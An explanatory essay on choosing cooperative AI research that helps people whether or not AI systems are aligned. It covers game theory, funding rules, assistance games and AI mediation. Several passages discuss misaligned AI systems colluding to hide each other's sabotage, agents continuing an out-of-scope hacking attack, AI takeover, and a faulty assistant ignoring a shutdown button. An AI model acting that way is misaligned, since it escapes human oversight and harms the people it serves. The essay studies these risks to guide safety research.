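# Choosing cooperative AI research that stays beneficial whether or not AI systems are aligned

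## Why research on AI cooperation can help or harm

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems, people and organisations can reach outcomes that are better for everyone involved, and tries to build systems and institutions that reach such outcomes more often. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that it should be a field of its own, because AI systems increasingly act for particular people whose aims can conflict. For example, two self-driving cars may need the same lane, or two assistants may try to schedule the same meeting at different times. The stakes of such conflicts would be far higher if states or companies let AI systems negotiate for them.

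Skill at cooperation benefits whoever has it. Two AI systems that can settle a dispute without fighting will spare their owners considerable losses, provided the systems work for their owners. But if the systems work only for themselves, people may be worse off when they cooperate than when they fight. Nobody yet knows which case will hold, so anyone who improves AI cooperation today faces sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad.

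### Cooperation when interests partly conflict

In game theory, a "game" is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the parties' interests agree. The range runs from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the rest, to pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In between are mixed-motive games, where the parties would all gain from some agreement but disagree about which one, or have reason to break it afterwards.

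Cooperation is impossible only when the players' interests are completely opposed, which is rare. If two players have two options each, and only the ranking of the outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player almost always creates room for a deal between two of them, though that deal may be against the third.

A cooperative capability is a skill that lets an agent reach outcomes that are better for all parties. Dafoe and colleagues group these skills under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they illustrate commitment with a traffic example. Driver A wants to cross several busy lanes. Driver B would happily make room, but only if A will keep moving and not stay in B's lane. Both would be better off if A could make a credible commitment, which is a promise that B has good reason to believe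 A will keep. Without one, B closes the gap and A has to wait.

A cooperative propensity is how readily an agent cooperates when it is able to, which is different from having the skill to cooperate. An agent may negotiate well but still prefer to fight, or be willing to cooperate but very bad at finding a deal that everyone would accept. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring the two separately, because researchers can infer little about real settings from agents cooperating in a simulated game until they know why the agents cooperated.

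### Serving a principal and working with others

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Intent alignment means the system is trying to do what its principal wants. Dafoe and colleagues call the relationship between principal and system "vertical", since the principal's wishes have priority over the machine's, and they place it largely outside their field. Cooperative AI research takes the agents' preferences as fixed and studies the "horizontal" problem, where several principals want different things and everyone's wishes matter.

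*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows that solving the vertical problem, aligning each agent with its principal, would not by itself solve the horizontal one, getting the agents to cooperate. A delegation game has several principals, each of whom leaves every decision to one agent. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but congestion lowers its score by 3 if both cars take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront. Suppose each car's scores match its passenger's preferences exactly. If the other car takes the beachfront, a car scores 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. If the other car takes the autobahn, it scores 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. So both cars take the autobahn, without disobeying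 their passengers, and score 3 each. If they had split up, they would have scored 6 and 2, an average of 4.

The loss can be much worse than one point. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some two-player games, the principals lose almost the whole range of welfare possible in the game, even though each agent plays perfectly and shares its principal's preferences perfectly. These games have only one equilibrium (a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice). They also prove that alignment and cooperative skill are independent in their model, meaning that either one can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other measures stay fixed.

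Their main theorem puts a ceiling on what the principals can lose. For the simple case where every agent plays without individual mistakes and all are equally well aligned, it comes to

L ≤ a(1 − A) + b(1 − C) + R

Here L is the gap between the principals' average welfare and the best they could have had. A is how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, and C is how much of the available gain from cooperation the agents capture. The constants a and b depend on the stakes, and R is a remainder that covers cases where the agents jointly give one principal's interests more weight than the principals' own stakes would. Perfect alignment removes only the A term, and perfect cooperation only the C term. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, likewise argues that individually aligned systems can still form a harmful collective in society at large.

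In simulations on small random games, with the other measures held at 0.9, Sourbut and colleagues found that the principals' welfare rose with each measure, and they report that the overall pattern held in larger games and other settings. But the measures' definitions allow an exception. When the alignment measure, A, is 0, each agent wants the exact opposite of what its principal wants. If the agents also weigh one another's interests in the same proportions as the principals' stakes, then anything that raises the agents' joint welfare, including better cooperation, lowers the principals' welfare.

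Three scenarios cover the range between these cases. In the aligned scenario, powerful AI systems serve different principals with different interests. In the misaligned scenario, several powerful AI systems exist and none serves people. In the mixed scenario, some serve people and others do not.

### The downsides that the field's founders named

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section of their agenda to the ways in which success could do damage. The most obvious is that cooperation can harm outsiders. By definition, it benefits those who cooperate, but not necessarily anyone else. For example, cryptocurrencies, the dark web and their reputation systems help criminals trust one another, and greater cohesion within one country can endanger its rivals.

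Cooperation can also undermine competition that benefits the public. Collusion is cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, as when bidders in an auction agree to keep the price down or firms agree to keep it up. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law which suggests that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely, even when the firms never explicitly communicate. AI agents have already shown something similar outside markets. Großmann recounts a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but continued with it. One agent said it did so partly because its peers were doing it.

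Some skills that help agents cooperate are dual-use capabilities, meaning they can also serve coercion, deception or manipulation. An agent that understands what another party needs can propose a better trade, but it can also exploit that party's weaknesses. Learning to send messages that others will believe helps both honest and dishonest agents, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Separating the good uses from the bad is hard because cooperation often depends on some coercion. For example, a contract works partly because the parties have exposed themselves to punishment if they break it.

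Despite these concerns, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a baseline hypothesis that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to make the world better off. One argument is that cooperation's main effect is to benefit the cooperators, while harms to outsiders are side effects and will often be smaller. Another is that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and end up about as evenly matched as before. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

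These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on progress being "broadly distributed". If AI systems become much better at dealing with one another and people do not, then people are no longer among the cooperators who benefit first, and coercive skills that only one side has do not cancel out. Some distributions of progress are better than others, which is the idea behind differential progress, the policy of advancing beneficial technology faster than technology that raises risk.

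### One hundred units

A small example shows how the effect of cooperation research depends on alignment. Two AI systems are competing for 100 units of resources. If they agree, all 100 units survive; otherwise they fight and destroy 40. They currently have a 50% chance of agreeing, and a research programme would raise it to 80%.

Suppose first that both systems serve people, so that every surviving unit goes to somebody. Before the research, people can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 units. Afterwards they can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. (This counts people as a single group. Those whose system bargains badly may see little of the extra 12.)

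Now suppose that neither system serves people and that peace between them leaves people with 0. The effect of the research then depends on what people get from a fight. If the fight distracts the systems enough for people to keep 10 units, the research cuts people's expected value from 5 to 2, because it makes the fight less likely. If the fight leaves people at −20, which is worse than having nothing, the same research raises their expected value from −10 to −4.

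| Whom the systems serve | People's value in peace | People's value in conflict | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both serve people | 100 | 60 | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| Neither serves people | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Neither serves people | 0 | −20 | −10 | −4 | +6 |

The change is always 0.3, the added chance of peace, multiplied by the difference between what people get from peace and what they get from conflict. The figures are invented, but the sign of the change depends only on whether people do better in peace or in conflict.

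The mixed scenario looks reassuring with only two systems. Suppose one serves people, peace would split the 100 units evenly, and each side has an even chance of winning all 60 units left after a fight. People then get 50 from peace and 30 on average from conflict, and the research raises their expected value from 40 to 46. A competent system that serves people would also refuse any peace that was worse for them than fighting.

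Adding a third system removes that protection, because two systems that serve nobody can make a pact against the one that serves people without its consent. If the pact would cut people's share from 33 units to 10, and research on cooperation makes the pact 30 percentage points more likely, people lose about 7 units on average. Designing a research portfolio, which divides money and effort among several research directions, involves judging whether gains in one scenario can make up for losses in another.

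### Whether conflict among misaligned systems helps people

Both figures tried for conflict in the misaligned scenario have defenders, as does the assumption that peace leaves people with nothing. The argument for that assumption is simpler. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers the worry that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could respect checks and balances among themselves but treat humans as an unchecked government would if it had little need of them. Its author expects reality to lie between that picture and a more hopeful one, and cannot tell which is closer. AI systems may also be able to coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by merging into a single agent, as Wei Dai suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. People would then have no rival AI system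 to play off against the merged one.

Some writers see disagreement among AI systems as a safeguard. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that people can get trustworthy work out of untrustworthy systems by making it hard for them to collude. Collusion is difficult when there are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, when they communicate only through narrow channels and do not interact repeatedly, and when a single defector can expose the plot. Drexler would have some systems propose answers and others compete to find fault with them. Brin (2026) also hopes for a wide enough variety of AI types that they can hold one another to account, and *The Polarity Problem Draft* suggests that humanity is likely to be safer if several systems share power than if one system has it all. If they are right, research that makes AI systems better at agreeing with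 one another removes this safeguard.

But a war between powerful AI systems would probably be terrible for people living nearby. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a speculative piece from Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of victorious AI systems' long-run resources, so even a very slight concern for humans could be enough to spare them. It would not be enough in an industrial race among AI systems that cannot coordinate, because any system that paused to protect people would fall behind. The notes add that a larger number of rogue systems makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for instance through a pandemic, and that threats aimed at people could lead to outcomes worse than death. However, an AI system that is still fighting for power might kill fewer people in order to keep human allies.

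The estimate that mercy would take few resources is also a reason to doubt the zero in the example. If peace among misaligned systems would leave people with 5 units, say, then the research would harm them only if conflict would have left them with more than 5.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for both criticism and destructive conflict between AI systems. Drexler has in mind question-answering systems that people assemble, that communicate through channels people control, and that compete by criticizing one another. When one system reports another's mistake, nothing is destroyed. The conflict in the example destroys 40 of 100 units, and the argument that people would benefit from that kind of conflict is much weaker, resting mainly on the systems being distracted and needing allies. So if AI systems are misaligned, whether the research helps or harms people probably depends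 on which kind of conflict it removes. Teaching AI systems to avoid wars may well help people even if the systems serve nobody, but teaching them to stop informing on one another could harm people, and the same skills could do both.

### Outcome and implementation robustness

Researchers facing this much uncertainty need a way to judge which proposals are robust. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), DiGiovanni sets out a distinction that he credits to Anni Leskelä. He calls a project robust to the extent that the argument for its doing more good than harm does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

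Every project tries to change some target, such as how often AI systems go to war with each other or how spiteful their preferences are. The target is outcome-robust if changing it in the intended direction would be good on balance, even given deep uncertainty. DiGiovanni's example of a failure is trying to ensure that humans, rather than misaligned AI, settle space. He thinks it is unclear which would be better, because both categories are so coarse and could differ in many ways.

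Implementation robustness requires that a project move its target in the intended direction without side effects that might outweigh the gain. DiGiovanni's example is AI safety work, which might make companies complacent and so raise the risk it was meant to lower. Or it might raise the risk of some other catastrophe, such as a great-power war with new weapons.

A project can meet one condition and fail the other, and DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check one and forget the other. "More peace between AI systems" fails the outcome condition because nobody can say with confidence whether it would help or hurt people in the misaligned scenario. In the aligned scenario, peace would help people, but a project can still do harm. Suppose researchers build a commitment tool for making promises, and the AI systems also use it to make threats. The probability of peace rises from 50% to 60%, but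 because the systems have bound themselves to carry out their threats, each remaining conflict destroys 80 units instead of 40. People's expected value falls from 80 units to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 units.

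## A funding rule that favours broadly beneficial capabilities

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that Macroscopic Ventures backed with $15 million, wants to prioritise progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments over progress on dual-use capabilities. It calls this differential progress on cooperative intelligence. Part of the rule's appeal is that funders do not seem to need to forecast whether AI systems will be aligned. But they do need to tell the two kinds of capability apart, which is very hard.

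### Seat belts and fast cars

The idea behind the rule comes from work on dangerous technology in general. Wen (2024) quotes a 2019 version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who recommended slowing down harmful technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up those that protect it. *Back-fire Risks*, a chapter of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum for newcomers, illustrates the idea with road deaths. Fast cars and seat belts both arrived eventually, but the number of people who died depended partly on how long drivers had the cars without the belts. Introducing seat belts ten years earlier would have saved lives without keeping any cars off the road.

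Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. They suggest bringing forward technologies that defend against a risk, make a risky technology safer, or replace it, as low-emission technologies replace fossil fuels. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and present the approach as an aid to wider governance, not a replacement for it.

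Both conditions are harder to meet for AI cooperation. As the foundation points out, the importance of seat belts might have been difficult to see before the first car accidents, and the worst conflicts between AI systems have not happened yet. A seat belt is also separate from the engine, so fitting one does not make the car faster, whereas a single skill may make an AI system both safer and more capable.

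Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for the rule in March 2022 at the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. They also said the rule's main practical requirement is a way to define and measure differential progress, because without one nobody can know whether they are making any.

### What the foundation has asked for

Three years later, the foundation was still looking for that definition. The top priorities in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* were understanding and evaluating the capabilities and propensities that matter for cooperation. The foundation's guidelines on capabilities, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, favour metrics that separate desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones. They also invite research on how far differential development is possible at all. It is sensible to fund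 research into whether the rule could work, but doing so suggests that reviewers did not yet have a reliable way to apply it to other proposals.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's other criteria had more effect on which research it funded. It preferred problems where agents have different objectives and generally excluded work on aligning one agent with one person. It also tried to avoid funding research that would soon happen anyway, such as work aimed at commercially valuable patents. Its grants up to then had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000.

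A larger fund followed in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names the partners as Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, with support from Google.org. Individual grants run up to $1 million over one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) confirms the sum, as "up to $10M", and lists four priorities:

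- realistic test environments for large numbers of agents
- the science of how populations of agents behave and fail
- stress-testing the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment
- methods for overseeing and controlling agents after deployment

Schmidt Sciences' full agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is stricter than the 2022 rule. The funders exclude work that mainly aims to make agents more capable, including more capable of cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motivation. Adding a safety analysis afterwards does not make a proposal eligible. They also exclude methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test the agents only alone or in pairs. This exclusion is useful because two agents that cooperate perfectly in a laboratory may form a cartel in a market.

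The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* add a test of "philanthropic fit", which requires a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Together, these conditions move money away from building cooperative skills and towards studying and containing agents that already have them. The other funders may be as responsible for this change as the foundation.

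### Four skills and their uses

The foundation's curriculum discusses four skills that are central to cooperation, and each has a harmful use close to its helpful one.

**Commitment.** In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a solution in which an agent commits to cooperate if and only if the other agent has committed to the same policy. A player who betrays such an agent gets 1 instead of 5, so the player does better to make the same commitment and get 3.

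The Center also describes how commitment could cause a conflict. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either finds out about the other's demand. The successors then demand 120% between them, and neither can back down.

**Modelling other minds.** Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think and feel. Suppose an AI buyer works out that a seller cares more about being paid quickly than about the price. It can offer to pay today in return for a discount, and both sides gain. But if it works out that the seller will go bankrupt without a sale by Friday, it can stall until Thursday night and then offer almost nothing.

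**Punishing defectors.** Suppose AI agents manage fishing boats that share a bay, and each boat would gain by taking more than its quota. If the other agents refuse to trade with any boat that cheats, each boat does better by keeping to its quota. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that social norms cannot function among agents that are unable to punish. But extortion and conspiracy also depend on the ability to punish. Eric Drexler hopes that a single defector would expose collusion among AI systems, but this is much less likely if the other systems can punish defectors.

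An agent can choose its moves partly for their effect on what another agent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can reward cooperation and answer betrayal with betrayal until its partner learns that cooperating is worthwhile. When repeatedly bargaining over 100 units, it can also refuse every split that gives it less than 80. Both agents lose something with each refusal, but a partner that learns from experience may eventually offer 80. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded FLAIR, a research group that studies how agents can take account of, and possibly influence, the learning of others, including humans.

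### What the rule can still select

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes essentially all capabilities that give influence over others as dual-use, and warns that a misaligned system would be much more dangerous with them than without them. It says there is no clear answer yet on what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI. For now, it advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose a direction or publish, to err on the side of caution, and to consult colleagues who care about safety.

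The rule might sort versions of a skill into good and bad, even though it cannot sort whole skills that way. The promise that solves the prisoner's dilemma is conditional on what the other agent has promised, whereas the demand for 60% is unconditional. Researchers could work on conditional promises and leave unconditional demands alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk has something like this in mind when it calls for differential progress on "cooperative commitments", and the 2026 funders likewise ask for mutually conditional commitments that people can verifiably revoke. Researchers might also be able to separate penalties for breaking an agreed rule from penalties for refusing a demand. Theory of mind is harder to divide, because a buyer who knows what the seller needs can use that knowledge to cooperate with the seller or to exploit them.

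Choosing the right version of a skill reduces the harm that agents do to one another, but does much less to reduce the harm that cooperating agents do to everyone else. Two misaligned AI systems could use the conditional promise described above, each agreeing to hide the other's sabotage if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Both would gain, and neither would threaten or deceive the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

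In DiGiovanni's terms, screening out dual-use skills makes a project more implementation-robust, but it does not make "more cooperation between AI systems" an outcome-robust target.

### Skills that companies will build anyway

One objection to selective funding is that companies will develop these skills whatever a charity does, because they want agents that negotiate well and can understand and persuade others. Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation observes that for some properties, the financial incentives are strong and the prospects for regulation are limited. The central question may then be how to reduce the risks as companies deploy such agents, rather than whether to allow them.

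This is a good reason not to expect much from a funder's restraint, but it is also a reason not to fund the skills. If a company would have built a better AI negotiator next year anyway, a grant brings the benefits forward by at most a year. It also brings the harmful uses forward, which leaves less time to develop safeguards. The Cooperative AI Foundation already asks of every research area, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?", and for commercially valuable skills the answer is often yes.

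The money is better spent on work that companies have less reason to do, such as finding out which of these skills agents have, when they use them and what restrains them. The Cooperative AI Foundation has moved in this direction. It announced a seminar for 5 November 2026 on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another, and it has funded a project on measuring coercion.

The objection is also weaker for the propensity to cooperate than for skill at influencing others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings that language models with stronger reasoning behave less cooperatively in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines failures to cooperate in what should be an easier case, where the helper loses nothing by helping. If greater capability does not make models more willing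 to cooperate, someone will have to work on that willingness separately, and a grant could make a real difference.

The fall in cooperation among stronger models also has a less worrying possible explanation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that models may cooperate in such experiments only because they are bad at strategy. Stronger models may betray more often because they are better at strategy, without any change in their motives. Even then, research would still be needed in the aligned scenario, where people lose when their agents betray one another. In the misaligned scenario, people might benefit if AI systems did not help one another.

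### A test based on general capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a different test for all safety research. They worry that work meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable in general. For example, one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which also helps anyone who wants to misuse it. They call such by-products "capabilities externalities".

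To pass the test, a project should at least improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. More cautious researchers should try to leave general capabilities about where they were. In either case, Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report a safety score alongside a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy at classifying images.

They include cooperative AI in their list of research areas on this condition. On their rough three-point scale, they rate it highest for importance and neglectedness and lowest for tractability. They value it partly because they think cooperating AI systems could jointly restrain misaligned or power-seeking ones.

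The milder version can allow projects that also improve potentially harmful abilities. Suppose a project raises agents' skill at finding fair deals from 10 to 20 and their general planning ability from 10 to 15. The ratio between the two improves from 1:1 to 4:3, but the agents are now 50% better at planning, including planning against people. The stricter version would rule this project out. The foundation's rule has the same weakness as the milder version, because it also compares one kind of progress with another.

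The two approaches also identify different problems, so a funder could reasonably apply both. A narrow technique for making threats believable might add nothing to general capabilities, and so raise no concern about externalities, but it would clearly be dual-use. Better general reasoning might help agents find good deals in a wide range of environments and still fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter test.

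Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer with the "developed anyway" argument, this time in favour of restraint. They say that plenty of other people are already advancing general capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results.

However, neither test deals with collusion. The hope that cooperative AI systems will restrain misaligned ones depends on enough of the cooperative systems being aligned. That cannot be true in the misaligned scenario. It may be true in the mixed scenario, but the misaligned systems there can also make pacts.

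### Whether "many environments" includes misaligned systems

The foundation's rule depends on what counts as a wide range of environments, and its wording leaves open whether these include environments where the AI systems serve nobody. Its stated purposes suggest that they should. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes "the benefit of all" as its fundamental concern and cites the alignment problem as an example of how greater capability can become dangerous. Schmidt Sciences goes further in its 2026 agenda, requesting tests of whether groups of agents coordinate to resist shutdown or subvert the controls on them. But it treats those tests as separate research projects and does not make passing them a condition for funding work on a cooperative skill.

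Including misaligned systems would not be enough if researchers measured only the combined welfare of the players, which is what "social welfare" in a game usually means. In the earlier example, people keep 10 units only if two misaligned systems fight, and the systems together get 100 from peace and 50 from fighting. Raising the chance of peace from 50% to 80% increases the systems' expected total from 75 to 90 but reduces people's expected share. A benchmark that adds up the players' scores would record a gain of 15, more than the gain of 12 in the aligned version of the example.

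Suppose researchers count only the benefit to people. The same skill is worth +12 in an aligned environment and −3 in a misaligned one. Across nine aligned environments and one misaligned one, the average is +10.5. Across one aligned environment and nine misaligned ones, it is −1.5. The designers of a benchmark choose that mixture, and it need not reflect how likely each future is. With these figures, the research has positive expected value if the chance of the aligned scenario is above 20%. Many funders would accept those odds, but they would be relying on a forecast about alignment, which the rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

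On its most natural reading, the rule allows a capability to qualify even if it does badly with misaligned systems, as long as it does well in enough other settings. Under a reading closer to its purposes, the foundation would report people's welfare separately for the aligned, misaligned and mixed scenarios, and count a likely loss in any of them against a project. None of the four skills clearly passes that test. Conditional promises do well in the aligned scenario, but in the other two their value depends on whether they prevent wars or protect conspiracies. The 2026 fund's work on detecting collusion and tracing failures to particular agents has a better chance of passing, because it mainly improves what people know about AI systems and adds less to what the systems can do for one another.

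## Putting human–AI cooperation before AI–AI cooperation

Funders could choose research by whose cooperation it improves, instead of sorting skills into good and bad ones. If cooperation mainly benefits those who cooperate, as Dafoe and colleagues argue, research on cooperation that includes people is less likely to lead to deals at people's expense. A deal that needs a person's consent has to offer that person something, whereas two misaligned AI systems can agree to hide each other's sabotage without asking anyone.

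Suppose people would keep 30 units if talks with an AI system failed. If they understand the terms, they will refuse any deal that gives them less than 30, however well the AI system bargains. This protection fails if people misjudge what a deal is worth, or if the AI system can use threats to make refusing more costly. It also covers only the people in the talks, so customers still lose if an AI mediator helps two companies agree to raise prices.

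The proposal covers AI assistants that cooperate with the people they serve, AI mediators that help people agree, and AI negotiators that bargain on someone's behalf. Negotiators give people the least protection, because if both sides use them, the AI systems bargain with each other.

### Helping someone without knowing their goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled assistance as a game between a person and an AI system that tries to serve the person's goal without knowing what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It works as follows:

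1. The person knows the goal. The AI system starts with only a probability for each goal the person might have.
2. The person and the AI system each act, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both get the same score, which depends on how well the result serves the person's goal.
4. The AI system updates its probabilities in light of what the person did, and the next round begins.

Because the scores are identical, the AI system has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. If the robot starts by treating all preferences as equally likely and assumes the person is acting as if alone, it will estimate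 that a paperclip is worth 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot learns that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

The players in an assistance game have no conflict of interest, so research on these games is closer to alignment than to most cooperative AI. That is an advantage for a funder who does not know whether AI systems will be aligned. Better assistance could make powerful AI systems that serve nobody less likely, whereas peace between AI systems changes only what happens once such systems exist. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation has generally excluded research on assistance games from its grants.

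Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant for a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, one of more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant predicts the plan and the person's next moves, then searches ahead for useful actions.

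In the study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four ways, in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed others like them. This is good evidence that the method works with real people, although helping to build a house from a fixed plan is much easier than helping with a goal that someone is still working out.

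The shared score is important for safety. In an earlier attempt with a different algorithm, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

### When the AI system misreads the person

To infer a goal from behaviour, an AI system needs a model of how people behave, and if that model is wrong, the system's help can do harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet because they cannot see the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the most extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. People may also still be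 learning what they like. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), assistance that ignored this was worse than no assistance in almost every case.

Sometimes the person cannot even correct the mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure that can have one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, a person who wants A must put the next block at the side, while a person who wants B could put it at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, it expects someone who wants B to choose the side half the time, so it treats that choice as only weak evidence for A. If it initially gave A a 30% probability, it would raise that to only 46% and build B. It would also build B if the person put the block on top, so someone who wants A cannot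 get it, whatever they do.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would then put the block on top, which fits only B, so the robot can infer that a block at the side means A. They prove that for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach the best joint strategy. However, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) shows that wrongly expecting a person to teach is worse than failing to notice that they are teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if the assumption is wrong, it makes the robot respond more to what the person does, which gives the person more control.

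A mistake in an AI system's goal can make it ignore an order to shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a 10% chance that programmers have put a plus sign where a minus sign should be. In half of those cases people lose 50 units, so the error lowers their expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since they can gain at most 2 when all goes well, they would be better off without the system. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty system treats it as certain that carrying on is better. If programmers hard-code obedience to the button, people's expected gain is 0.9 units, unless the system finds a way to avoid the button.

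These failures are a reason to make assistants more obedient than the theory recommends. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of a person does at least as well by acting on the person's inferred preferences as by following every order. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

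### Helping people agree with one another

When an AI system serves several people, some of them may try to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to this case. For example, if a heating system averages what housemates ask for, someone who wants 21 degrees may ask for 28.

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.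 The machine chose one by simulating an election with the predicted rankings, and it repeated this process to produce several statements. Participants then ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the machine used the criticisms to draft new versions.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the machine and the humans summarised the opinions.

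The machine also made groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation, but it did not change in a separate set of 75 groups where people only read and rated one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar gains. After its discussions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

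These results are strong evidence for mediation but weaker evidence that the mediator should be an AI system. The human mediators were not professionals, and opinions converged similarly in the rounds where their statements won. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

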